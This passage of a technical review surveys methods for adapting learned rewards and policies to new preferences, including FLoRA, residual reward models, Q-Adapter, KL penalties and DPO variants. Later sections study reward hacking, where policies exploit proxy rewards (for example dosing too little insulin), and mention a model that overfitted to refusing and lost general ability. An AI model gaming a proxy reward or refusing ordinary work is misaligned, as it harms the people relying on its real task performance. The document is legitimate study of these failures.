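A reward model can also forget too much of what it has learned. If a new user gives 200 labels about which side the arm should approach from, and training adjusts every weight to fit them, the network may stop rewarding the arm for closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. Policies can forget skills too, but when the reward model forgets, even a policy trained from scratch on its rewards will learn the wrong thing.

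### Two hundred labels about the right-hand side

In their Drawer Close experiment, Marta and colleagues trained the original reward model on 5,000 comparisons. When they fine-tuned all its weights on the 200 labels favouring the right, only a narrow region of states and actions still scored highly. A policy trained on this reward prioritised avoiding the left side over closing the drawer. They give the example of a robot that pushes the table from the right instead.

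Two hundred pairs of 50-step segments contain at most 20,000 states, many of them nearly identical, but every update to the shared weights can also change the scores of states outside those segments. The labels contained information about the original task, because a program computed them, with an error rate of about 10%, from the sum of the task reward and a style reward. The style reward is negative when the arm is on the left and zero otherwise.

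Marta and colleagues liken this fine-tuning to Hejna and Sadigh's 2022 method, which resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights. But Marta and colleagues' reward model was trained on a single task without meta-learning, so the result is weak evidence against resetting.

### Training a small correction

FLoRA, the remedy Marta and colleagues propose, borrows low-rank adaptation (LoRA) from language models. A layer of the reward model multiplies its input $c$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. FLoRA freezes that matrix and adds a product of two smaller ones:

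$$h=W_0c+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAc$$

For a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix and $B$ is $d \times r$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so adaptation starts from the old reward. A full matrix between two layers of 256 units has 65,536 weights, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 16 have 8,192 in total.

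At rank 1, $Ac$ is a single number, a weighted sum of the inputs. It could measure how far left the hand is, and $B$ would then determine how much that number raises or lowers each unit in the layer. This suits a preference for one side over the other. But the correction applies to every input, including states that don't appear in any new clip. Freezing $W_0$ lets a developer recover the old reward by removing the correction, but it doesn't guarantee that the corrected reward still values the old task.

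On Drawer Close, the reward adapted with FLoRA stayed closer to the original than the one adapted with full fine-tuning. Marta and colleagues measured this with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best. The distance was 0.216 for FLoRA and 0.327 for full fine-tuning.

Results from language models also suggest that low-rank adaptation reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming instructions scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with rank-64 LoRA, compared with 0.414 after full fine-tuning. When the models were trained on mathematics, rank-256 LoRA caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA and added a penalty for changing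 weights that matter to the old task. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced or slowed learning.

### What the protection cost

The table gives returns on the original task and on the new style, averaged over five runs. Higher is better in both columns, and the highest possible style score for the two arm tasks is zero. SURF fine-tunes the whole network but creates extra labels by shortening labelled clips and by labelling new pairs whenever the reward model is at least 99% confident.

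| Task and number of new labels | Fine-tuning: task | Fine-tuning: style | SURF: task | SURF: style | FLoRA: task | FLoRA: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Close, 200 | 2,971 | −18 | 3,506 | −126 | 3,576 | −94 |
| Drawer Close, 400 | 3,412 | −10.65 | 4,203 | −1.04 | 4,622 | −3.87 |
| Button Press, 200 | 210 | −22 | 738 | −21 | 1,044 | −13 |
| Button Press, 400 | 1,290 | −7.41 | 1,941 | −13.40 | 1,825 | −4.40 |
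| Walker, 50 | 328 | 722 | 577 | 775 | 482 | 633 |
| Walker, 100 | 333 | 864 | 632 | 856 | 686 | 917 |

FLoRA can use a pre-trained policy, but according to the paper's appendix, the policy in each experiment was trained from scratch. This makes the comparison a fairly clean test of the rewards.

With 200 labels on Drawer Close, FLoRA retained more of the original task than fine-tuning but did much worse on the new preference, while with 400 it did better on both. The same reversal occurred between 50 and 100 labels for the simulated walker, and between 20 and 50 for the cheetah. Across six simulated tasks, each with two label budgets, FLoRA beat fine-tuning on the original task in all 12 comparisons and on the new preference in eight. With very few labels, protecting the old reward can prevent much of the adaptation.

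With 200 labels on Drawer Close, task returns varied widely between runs (3,576 ± 927 for FLoRA and 2,971 ± 854 for fine-tuning), so the difference in style is clearer than the difference in task performance. An arm that stays on the right and ignores the drawer gets a perfect style score of zero, so part of fine-tuning's better style score may come from doing less of the task. Marta and colleagues report that FLoRA's combined return on this task was on average 19% higher than the alternatives', but task returns are in the thousands and style returns mostly in the tens, so that figure mainly reflects task performance.

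On Button Press, forgetting the original task worsened both scores. Marta and colleagues point out that a robot cannot adapt to a preference about how to press the button if it can no longer reach the button.

The weight $\alpha$ lets a developer choose the balance between style and the original task. In the cheetah task, a larger weight improved style but lowered the return on the original task, while varying the rank from 2 to 32 had little effect on style. On Drawer Close, combining FLoRA with SURF's extra labels worked better than either alone, scoring 3,945 and −81 with 200 labels, and 4,691 and −0.48 with 400.

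Keeping the original comparisons and training on them alongside the new ones seems an obvious alternative. With 200 labels on Drawer Close, this scored 2,432 on the task and −29 on style, so old data alone did not solve the problem. *HPSv3++* (2026), which adapts a reward model for generated images, uses old data to adjust the updates themselves. It compares the gradient from new labels, $g_{\text{new}}$, with the gradient from old ones, $g_{\text{ref}}$, and can remove the component they share:

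$$g_{\text{proj}}=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

A small step along the projected gradient leaves the loss on that old batch unchanged to first order. FLoRA needs no old data, which is an advantage when a robot's manufacturer hasn't released any.

### A walking robot and a real drawer

Marta and colleagues also adapted Spot, a four-legged robot, from following a person in any position to following on one side. They trained in simulation with 100 synthetic labels, then tested the policy on the real robot from 20 positions. A trial succeeded if Spot came within half a metre of its goal.

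| Result | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Trials that triggered built-in collision avoidance | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

The difference between 65% and 75% is only two trials, so SURF's higher success rate means little. Its near-collisions are more worrying, and its average distance implies that its five failures ended an average of at least 3 metres from the goal, in a room 3 metres wide. Fine-tuning succeeded in only 10% of trials, but its average distance was almost the same as FLoRA's, so many of its failures must have ended only slightly outside the half-metre limit.

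In a separate experiment, a real robot arm learned to close a drawer slowly. Over six trials per method, FLoRA pushed the drawer 2.58 cm on average, SURF 1.40 cm and fine-tuning 0.05 cm. FLoRA was also the slowest, as intended. No method closed the drawer completely, because the drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

### Adding a correction to a fixed reward

FLoRA changes the inside of the old network. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, leave the old reward $r^0$ intact and train a separate network $r'$ to correct its output:

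$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The old reward doesn't have to be a neural network. Cao and colleagues tried simple distance formulas, reward code written by GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. When they fine-tuned a reward inferred from demonstrations on Button Press, success stalled at 20%. Using the same reward as the fixed part of a residual model gave 100% success. Fine-tuning failed because the gradients fell almost to zero when training switched from the demonstration loss to the preference loss, so the reward model stopped learning rather than forgetting what it had learned.

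The fixed reward also made learning more robust to labeling mistakes. With 10% of labels wrong on Button Press, a preference-learning baseline reached 16% success and the residual version with a distance formula reached 98.8%. With 15% wrong, they reached 2.3% and 46%. Most of these experiments used thousands of labels, but the residual version learned to open a window faster than PEBBLE with 400 labels from five volunteers.

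The correction's output lies between −1 and 1 at each step, so it can change the difference between two steps' rewards by at most 2. If the old reward favours a step to the left by 3, that step will still be ahead by 1 after the largest possible correction. Cao and colleagues therefore scale down an old reward whose standard deviation exceeds 1. Even then, a rarely seen behaviour could score more than two standard deviations below the usual one, and the correction could not make up the difference.

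An old reward can also favour the wrong behaviour less obviously, through the way it combines its terms. GPT-5's reward for the walker added terms for speed, upright posture and height, so a walker that stood still earned half the maximum. The benchmark multiplies posture by speed and gives standing still only a sixth of the maximum. The correction first had to cancel the reward for standing, and the walker learned more slowly than with a simple formula that rewarded only an upright posture.

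### Q-Adapter and an unknown old reward

Sometimes a developer has the old policy but not the reward that trained it. This is common with language models, which are policies that choose the next token (a word or part of one). *Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts such a model to maximise $\lambda r_1+r_2$, where $r_1$ is the unknown old reward, $r_2$ represents the new preference, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old reward counts.

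They can do this without $r_1$ because a policy trained to maximise a reward carries information about it. The new policy is

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+\hat Q(s,a)}{\tilde\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the old policy, $\alpha_0$ grows with $\lambda$, and $\tilde\alpha$ controls randomness. The learned residual Q-function, $\hat Q$, is the value of an action under the combined reward minus $\lambda$ times its value under the old reward. Q-Adapter converts $\hat Q$ into the reward $r_2$ it implies and fits that reward to the new comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. *MEReQ* (2024) applies the same residual idea when people intervene in a policy's behaviour instead of comparing clips.

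Suppose the old model outputs token A 90% of the time and token B 10%, and $\hat Q$ is 3 higher for B than for A. With $\alpha_0=\tilde\alpha=1$, the odds of B become $e^3/9$, or about 2.2 to 1, so the new model outputs B 69% of the time. Doubling $\alpha_0$ alone reduces this to 20%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used Q-Adapter to adapt an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to preferences in four subject areas. The model scored 67.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before adaptation and 66.3 to 66.8 afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the score to 61.6 to 64.6. GPT-4o preferred Q-Adapter's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 54% to 64% of comparisons. The baselines also used LoRA, so low-rank training alone did not prevent these losses. Q-Adapter still lost about 6 to 7 points in mathematics and 8 to 12 in following instructions.

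Language models often forget an earlier task only partially, even without such protection. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model first to prefer harmless answers, then to prefer helpful ones. The margin by which the model favoured harmless answers fell from 0.925 to 0.707 after the second stage.

### When the old reward misleads

Residual reward models and Q-Adapter both add a new reward to an old one, but they give different results when the old reward conflicts with the new preferences. Suppose the old reward gives a left-hand closing 4 more units of return than a right-hand one, and the new user chooses the right-hand one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the right-hand closing should then lead by about 2. A residual reward model fits the total reward to the labels, so its correction favours the right-hand closing by 6, which gives the intended lead of 2. Q-Adapter's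 approach fits only the new reward, $r_2$, to the labels, so $r_2$ favours the right-hand closing by 2. Adding the old reward with weight $\lambda=1$ then leaves the left-hand closing ahead by 2. The user gets the right-hand closing only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

The result changes if the user judges only the side of approach and ignores whether the drawer shuts. The user might then prefer a miss from the right to a successful closing from the left. A model that fits the total reward to this label will learn that the miss is better, which is a form of reward forgetting. Fitting the new preference separately and adding the old reward back would still favour closing the drawer. The developer therefore needs to know whether the labels express an overall judgement or only the new preference. Q-Adapter also assumes that the old policy is optimal for its reward. If that policy closes the drawer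 from the left even though its reward doesn't favour that side, the method will still treat the left approach as behaviour to preserve.

A prior reward that is wrong in a simple way may be easy to correct. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the distance formula they used as the prior reward on Button Press, the residual model still reached 100% success. The correction takes the prior reward's score as an input, so it could learn that low scores went with preferred behaviour. But on Door Unlock, the residual model with the reversed reward learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior reward.

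Residual reward models did much worse with the faulty hand-written rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested. Even a large set of preferences was not enough, because the faulty reward did not lead the policy to behaviour from which the model could learn the correction. The outcomes probably differ because a reversed sign shows up in almost any pair of clips.

Marta and colleagues warn that low-rank adaptation may also be insufficient, even at high rank, if the reward model needs major changes. If enough of a user's preferences reverse, the old model may contain nothing worth preserving. In a *PEARL* (2026) simulation where half the preferences flipped, a model that stopped learning scored 0.541, about the same as random choice (0.542). *PEARL*'s method, which selectively forgets old preferences, reached 0.641 after ten passes through the data.

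Before adapting the reward, a developer can look for this problem by checking how often the old reward predicts the new labels, ideally separately for each kind of pair. If a drawer reward ranks closing above hovering but does no better than chance on left against right, it is worth keeping and needs only a small correction. If it consistently ranks the user's preferred closings lower, it needs a correction large enough to reverse that ranking, which a method that protects the old reward may prevent.

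## Penalising the policy for leaving the prior

A developer who doubts an adapted reward can limit how far the policy follows it, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the new policy's behaviour departs from the prior policy's. This KL penalty protects old skills and makes errors in the reward harder to exploit, but it also discourages changes that the person asked for.

### The objective and its optimum

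Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the prior policy produces behaviour $x$, $\pi(x)$ the same probability for the new policy, and $r(x)$ the learned reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the new policy's own behaviour:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Suppose the prior policy closes the drawer from the left (behaviour A) 99% of the time and from the right (behaviour B) 1% of the time. A new policy that always does A has a divergence from the prior of $\ln(1/0.99)\approx 0.01$ nats, and one that always does B has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.01)\approx 4.6$ nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.

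Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of reward. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

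$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. For a policy that acts step by step, the same formula applies to each action, with the expected future reward minus future penalties in place of $r$.

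### The prior policy as a Bayesian prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats $\pi_0$ as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In the paper's example, $r(x)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the best policy writes what the original language model would have written, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

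Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This is a failure because a language model should produce varied text, and they conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning such models. The argument is weaker for control tasks, because it is not a failure if a robot arm always closes a drawer in the best way.

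The Bayesian reading can also be misleading for adaptation to a new user, because the prior reflects what the old policy did, which may have little to do with what users are likely to want. If the old policy closes drawers from the left only because its training happened to start that way, a 99% prior for the left overstates how likely a new user is to want that.

The evidence also does not grow stronger with more labels, as ordinary Bayesian evidence would. Eight choices out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 give the same fitted reward gap, and so the same final policy at a given $\beta$. A learner that tracked its uncertainty about the user would move much further from the prior after 1,000 labels than after ten. To get that effect from the penalty, a developer has to lower $\beta$ as labels accumulate, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings.

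### Ten labels for a rare behaviour

Suppose a person compares closing from the left with closing from the right ten times and chooses the right eight times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward for B exceeds the reward for A by $\ln(8/2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The best policy's odds of B are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 4^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the odds are 4 to 99, so the arm closes the drawer from the right about 4% of the time, even though the person preferred that in 80% of comparisons. At $\beta=0.3$ the share is 51%, and at $\beta=0.1$ it is over 99.9%. Reducing $\beta$ by a factor of ten therefore takes the policy from almost no adaptation to almost complete adaptation.

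Lowering $\beta$ therefore removes the anchoring, but it also makes the outcome depend on one or two labels.

| Times the person chose B | Share of B at β = 1 | Share of B at β = 0.3 | Share of B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1.5% | 4% | 37% |
| 7 of 10 | 2.3% | 15% | 98% |
| 8 of 10 | 3.9% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 9 of 10 | 8.3% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A user who prefers A 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of choosing B at least seven times out of ten. At $\beta=0.1$, such a sample produces a policy that does B at least 98% of the time. If all ten labels favour B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and no $\beta$ restrains the policy, unless something such as early stopping keeps the reward finite.

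Behaviour that no label covers is a greater danger. The example can be extended with a third behaviour, C, in which the arm rams the drawer. The prior does this once in 1,000 episodes, none of the ten comparisons includes it, and the reward model scores it 2 above A. At $\beta=1$ the best policy does C 0.7% of the time. C's share rises to 28% at $\beta=0.3$, the setting that brings B to about half in the two-way example, and to 98% at $\beta=0.1$. The penalty depends only on how rare a behaviour was under the prior, so a setting loose enough to allow a rare behaviour we want will also allow unwanted ones that score well by mistake.

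An experiment on a language model shows a milder version of this trade-off. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained a model to refuse harmful requests, using the model's own confidence as the reward. With a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, the model reached its highest safety score, 99.7%, but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test, apparently because it had overfitted to refusing. With a coefficient of 0.005, it scored 98.3% on safety and had the best general abilities.

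If the prior never does B, then $\pi_0(B)=0$, and $\pi_0(B)e^{r/\beta}$ is zero for every positive $\beta$. Neither a higher reward nor more labels can change this. Neural-network policies seldom give a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If a behaviour has a prior probability of one in a million and a reward advantage of $\ln 4$, $\beta$ has to fall to about 0.1 before the best policy does it half the time. Even then, training has to sample the behaviour before it can reinforce it.

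### Testing the penalty on a robot policy

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applies this objective to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it over many steps into a sequence of robot actions. Training one usually takes 100 to 200 human demonstrations per task, so adapting an existing policy is attractive.

Chen and colleagues run the pre-trained policy, show a person pairs of single moments from those runs, and fit a Bradley–Terry reward to 1,024 labelled pairs. That is more than few-shot learning usually allows, although labelling them at four seconds each would take only a little over an hour. They then fine-tune the policy with reinforcement learning. The probability of a finished action sequence is hard to compute, so they penalise the sum of the KL divergences over the refinement steps, which is an upper bound on the divergence they want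 to limit.

The simulation experiments covered three preferences. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and has to keep its hand out of one corner of the workspace. In the two stacking tasks, the robot places one block on another, and the person prefers the centres to line up in one task and the sides to line up in the other.

| Preference | Measure of the preference | Before | After | Task success before | Task success after |
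|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, avoid a corner | Runs that avoid it | 0% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Stacking, align centres | Final distance | 3.91 cm | 0.94 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Stacking, align sides | Final angle | 33.0° | 21.2° | 88% | 96% |

The paper describes the Push-T percentages as the share of runs that enter the corner, but its other results make sense only if they are the share that avoid it. Success fell in Push-T because the hand had to take a longer route, and the average run went from 58 steps to 120. In stacking, the preference helped with the task, since well-aligned blocks are less likely to fall.

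Chen and colleagues then varied the weight of the penalty. In Push-T, a large weight left the policy's behaviour almost unchanged. A small weight let the policy follow the new reward more closely, but its success rate fell sharply. In the stacking tasks, the effect was less regular.

The Push-T result matches the formula's prediction, but it also depends on how the reward was designed. The person judged only where the hand was, so nothing in the learned reward favoured pushing the block to its target, and only the penalty could preserve the original task. A reward that still favoured the task, as FLoRA and residual reward models aim to provide, would make the penalty less necessary and might allow a smaller weight. The experiment doesn't test that combination.

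### Direct preference optimisation

With a penalty, the learned reward and the prior policy are at least separate objects that a developer can inspect and change independently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for fine-tuning language models, merges them. It starts from the rearranged optimum, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. In the notation used above, it is

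$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the prior policy, which this literature calls the reference. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two responses. DPO puts the log-ratio straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the ratios fit the labels. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this removes the need for a separate reward model and for reinforcement learning.

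The reward in DPO is therefore always relative to the prior, and which behaviour it favours can depend on the reference used. With $\beta=1$, the policy that does B 4% of the time has an implied reward that favours B by $\ln 4$ when measured against the prior that did B 1% of the time, but favours A by about 3.2 when measured against a reference that does A and B equally often.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on about 64,000 comparisons at several values of $\beta$. The table gives results for the Mistral-based model. The score is GPT-4's rating of how well the model follows instructions. The other columns show how often the preferred response in a held-out pair received the higher reward, and how often the policy gave it the higher probability.

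| β | Instruction-following score | Ranked correctly by the reward | Ranked correctly by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the value used in earlier work, the implied reward was right in 72% of pairs, but the policy still gave the worse response a higher probability in about half of them. The labels had changed the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the prior's without reversing the prior's ranking. Lowering $\beta$ corrected more of the rankings, but at 0.005 response quality fell, and the other model, Tulu 2, degenerated. The policy's ranking is a rough measure because long responses have low probabilities however good they are.

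Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to the training signal. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the current policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. The strength of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

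In their example, $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$. The policy still favours the rejected response by a factor of $e\approx 2.7$, but the weight has already fallen to 0.12 because the reference favoured that response much more strongly. They call this premature satisfaction.

A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference aligned by another preference method ranked about 45% of training pairs incorrectly. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that stronger reference models helped only when they resembled the model in training, for example in architecture or pre-training data.

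Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, a small change to DPO that replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so the reference counts only when it agrees with the label. In the example above, the weight becomes 0.73. On two instruction-following benchmarks, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO.

The drawer example suggests why this works and what its drawback is. With eight of ten labels for B and $\beta=1$, ordinary DPO ends with B at 4%, while HyPO's loss is lowest with B at about 75%. But if the labels split five to five, HyPO still raises B from 1% to 9%. It leaves the prior out of the pairs where B won and keeps it in the pairs where A won, so evenly divided labels count as evidence for the rarer behaviour. Such errors may matter little with tens of thousands of varied comparisons, but with ten labels on one question, HyPO would be much more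 sensitive to noise than DPO.

### Personalising from four or eight labels

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can learn from a few labels when the prior has already been trained on many different preferences. Their language model takes a user's labelled comparisons as part of its prompt and answers a new question without any change to its weights. They generated more than a million comparisons from synthetic users and trained the model to predict each user's remaining choices from a few examples. This is meta-learning, as in the 2022 robot method, with users in place of tasks.

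The training loss compares the policy with a reference, as DPO does, but aims for a fixed margin. With $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ defined as for DPO, the loss on a pair is

$$\left(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the target is a shift of 5 in log-odds, which would take a response from 1% to 60%. Because the target is finite, unanimous labels do not push the policy without limit, whereas in DPO they would. But the shift is still measured from the reference, so a behaviour that began with a probability of one in a million would end up at about one in 7,000.

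On a task where users differed in how long and how favourable they liked reviews to be, judges preferred the model's answers over the original model's 78% of the time with four labels and 80% with eight. For types of user between those in training, the figures were 71% and 74%. As with ANOLE's ten questions, most of the model's information about each kind of user has to come from training.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method with 50 people, who each answered 11 questions. Participants preferred its responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied responses 72% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to personalisation, because the human study did not include a baseline trained with the same kind of loss but apparently without any user's examples. In the simulated version of the task, that baseline won 72% of comparisons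 with the original model, while the method won 83%. None of the experiments varied the reference policy.

FSPO contributes a different kind of prior, a policy trained on many users. Such a policy can assign high probabilities to different behaviours depending on the labels it is given, and then adaptation requires no large departure from the prior. A policy trained on one way of closing a drawer, by contrast, assigns low probabilities to the alternatives whoever the user is.

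### The case for staying close

The case for the penalty is that people who design or learn a reward usually check it against familiar behaviour, so it tends to be reliable there and unreliable elsewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a learned or hand-written reward $\tilde R$ as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation $\rho>0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

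They measure distance from the base policy with the $\chi^2$ divergence between occupancy measures, where a policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. The gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

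$$\frac1\rho\left(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and $\chi^2=1$, the true return is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.5. With $\chi^2=4$, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the new policy only does things that the base policy does 1% of the time, $\chi^2$ is at least 99, and the proxy gain would have to exceed about six standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy visits any state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

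The experiments used a language model with a learned reward and the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks on which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested reward repair. The table gives median true returns over five runs, where higher is better. Returns for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
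|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in all five tasks, while training with the $\chi^2$ penalty beat the base policy in all five. This is strong evidence that staying close to the base policy can prevent disasters. The usual KL penalty on actions was less reliable. It barely improved results in the pandemic task and didn't improve them in the insulin task. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which is a small change in its actions, and eventually push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Occupancy measures capture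 this change because they depend on the states the policy reaches. For a language model that gives single responses, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing actions.

The $\chi^2$ penalty also rises faster than the KL divergence. For a state and action that the new policy visits 100 times as often as the base policy does, the KL divergence includes the logarithm of that ratio, 4.6, while $\chi^2$ includes roughly the ratio itself. This helps against reward hacking, but it would also increase the penalty for turning a rare right-hand closing into the usual one.

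The pandemic row shows how staying close to the base policy can limit improvement. The $\chi^2$ penalty recovered only about 11% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and the best of all the penalties tested recovered 21%. The reported results also use the coefficient that gave the highest true return for each kind of penalty. A developer who has only a learned reward cannot choose the coefficient this way because they cannot measure true returns.

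Stopping training early may give the same benefit as an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that Gao and colleagues compared the two in language models and found that, at the same distance from the original model, a KL penalty produced more learned reward than early stopping but no more true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a penalty of this kind still trusts one particular proxy. They instead train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which leads to the objective

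$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's in all the environments tested, and their average returns were higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. The new expression is also a lower bound on the gain in true return. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and $g=\chi^2=1$, it guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. However, both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g>\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so the new one guarantees a larger improvement near the prior but doesn't extend the distance over which an improvement is certain. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that where the reference policy never goes, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

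### Priors that are too sure of themselves

A KL penalty also assumes that the prior policy's probabilities are meaningful in every state the new policy visits. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this assumption often fails for policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Such a policy commonly outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each state. In states far from any demonstration, the variance should be large because the network has no basis for choosing an action, but they found that it shrank towards zero.

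The penalty contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the new policy's mean action. If the two means differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats per step with a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats with a variance of 0.001. The resulting pull on the new policy also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$. The policy therefore has to copy the prior most exactly in the places where the prior knows least.

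To isolate the effect of the prior's variance, Rudner and colleagues trained a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door, using several priors with the same mean actions but different variances. Following the mean actions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time, so the penalty had made it much worse than the prior. Neither setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 nor averaging several networks fixed this. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

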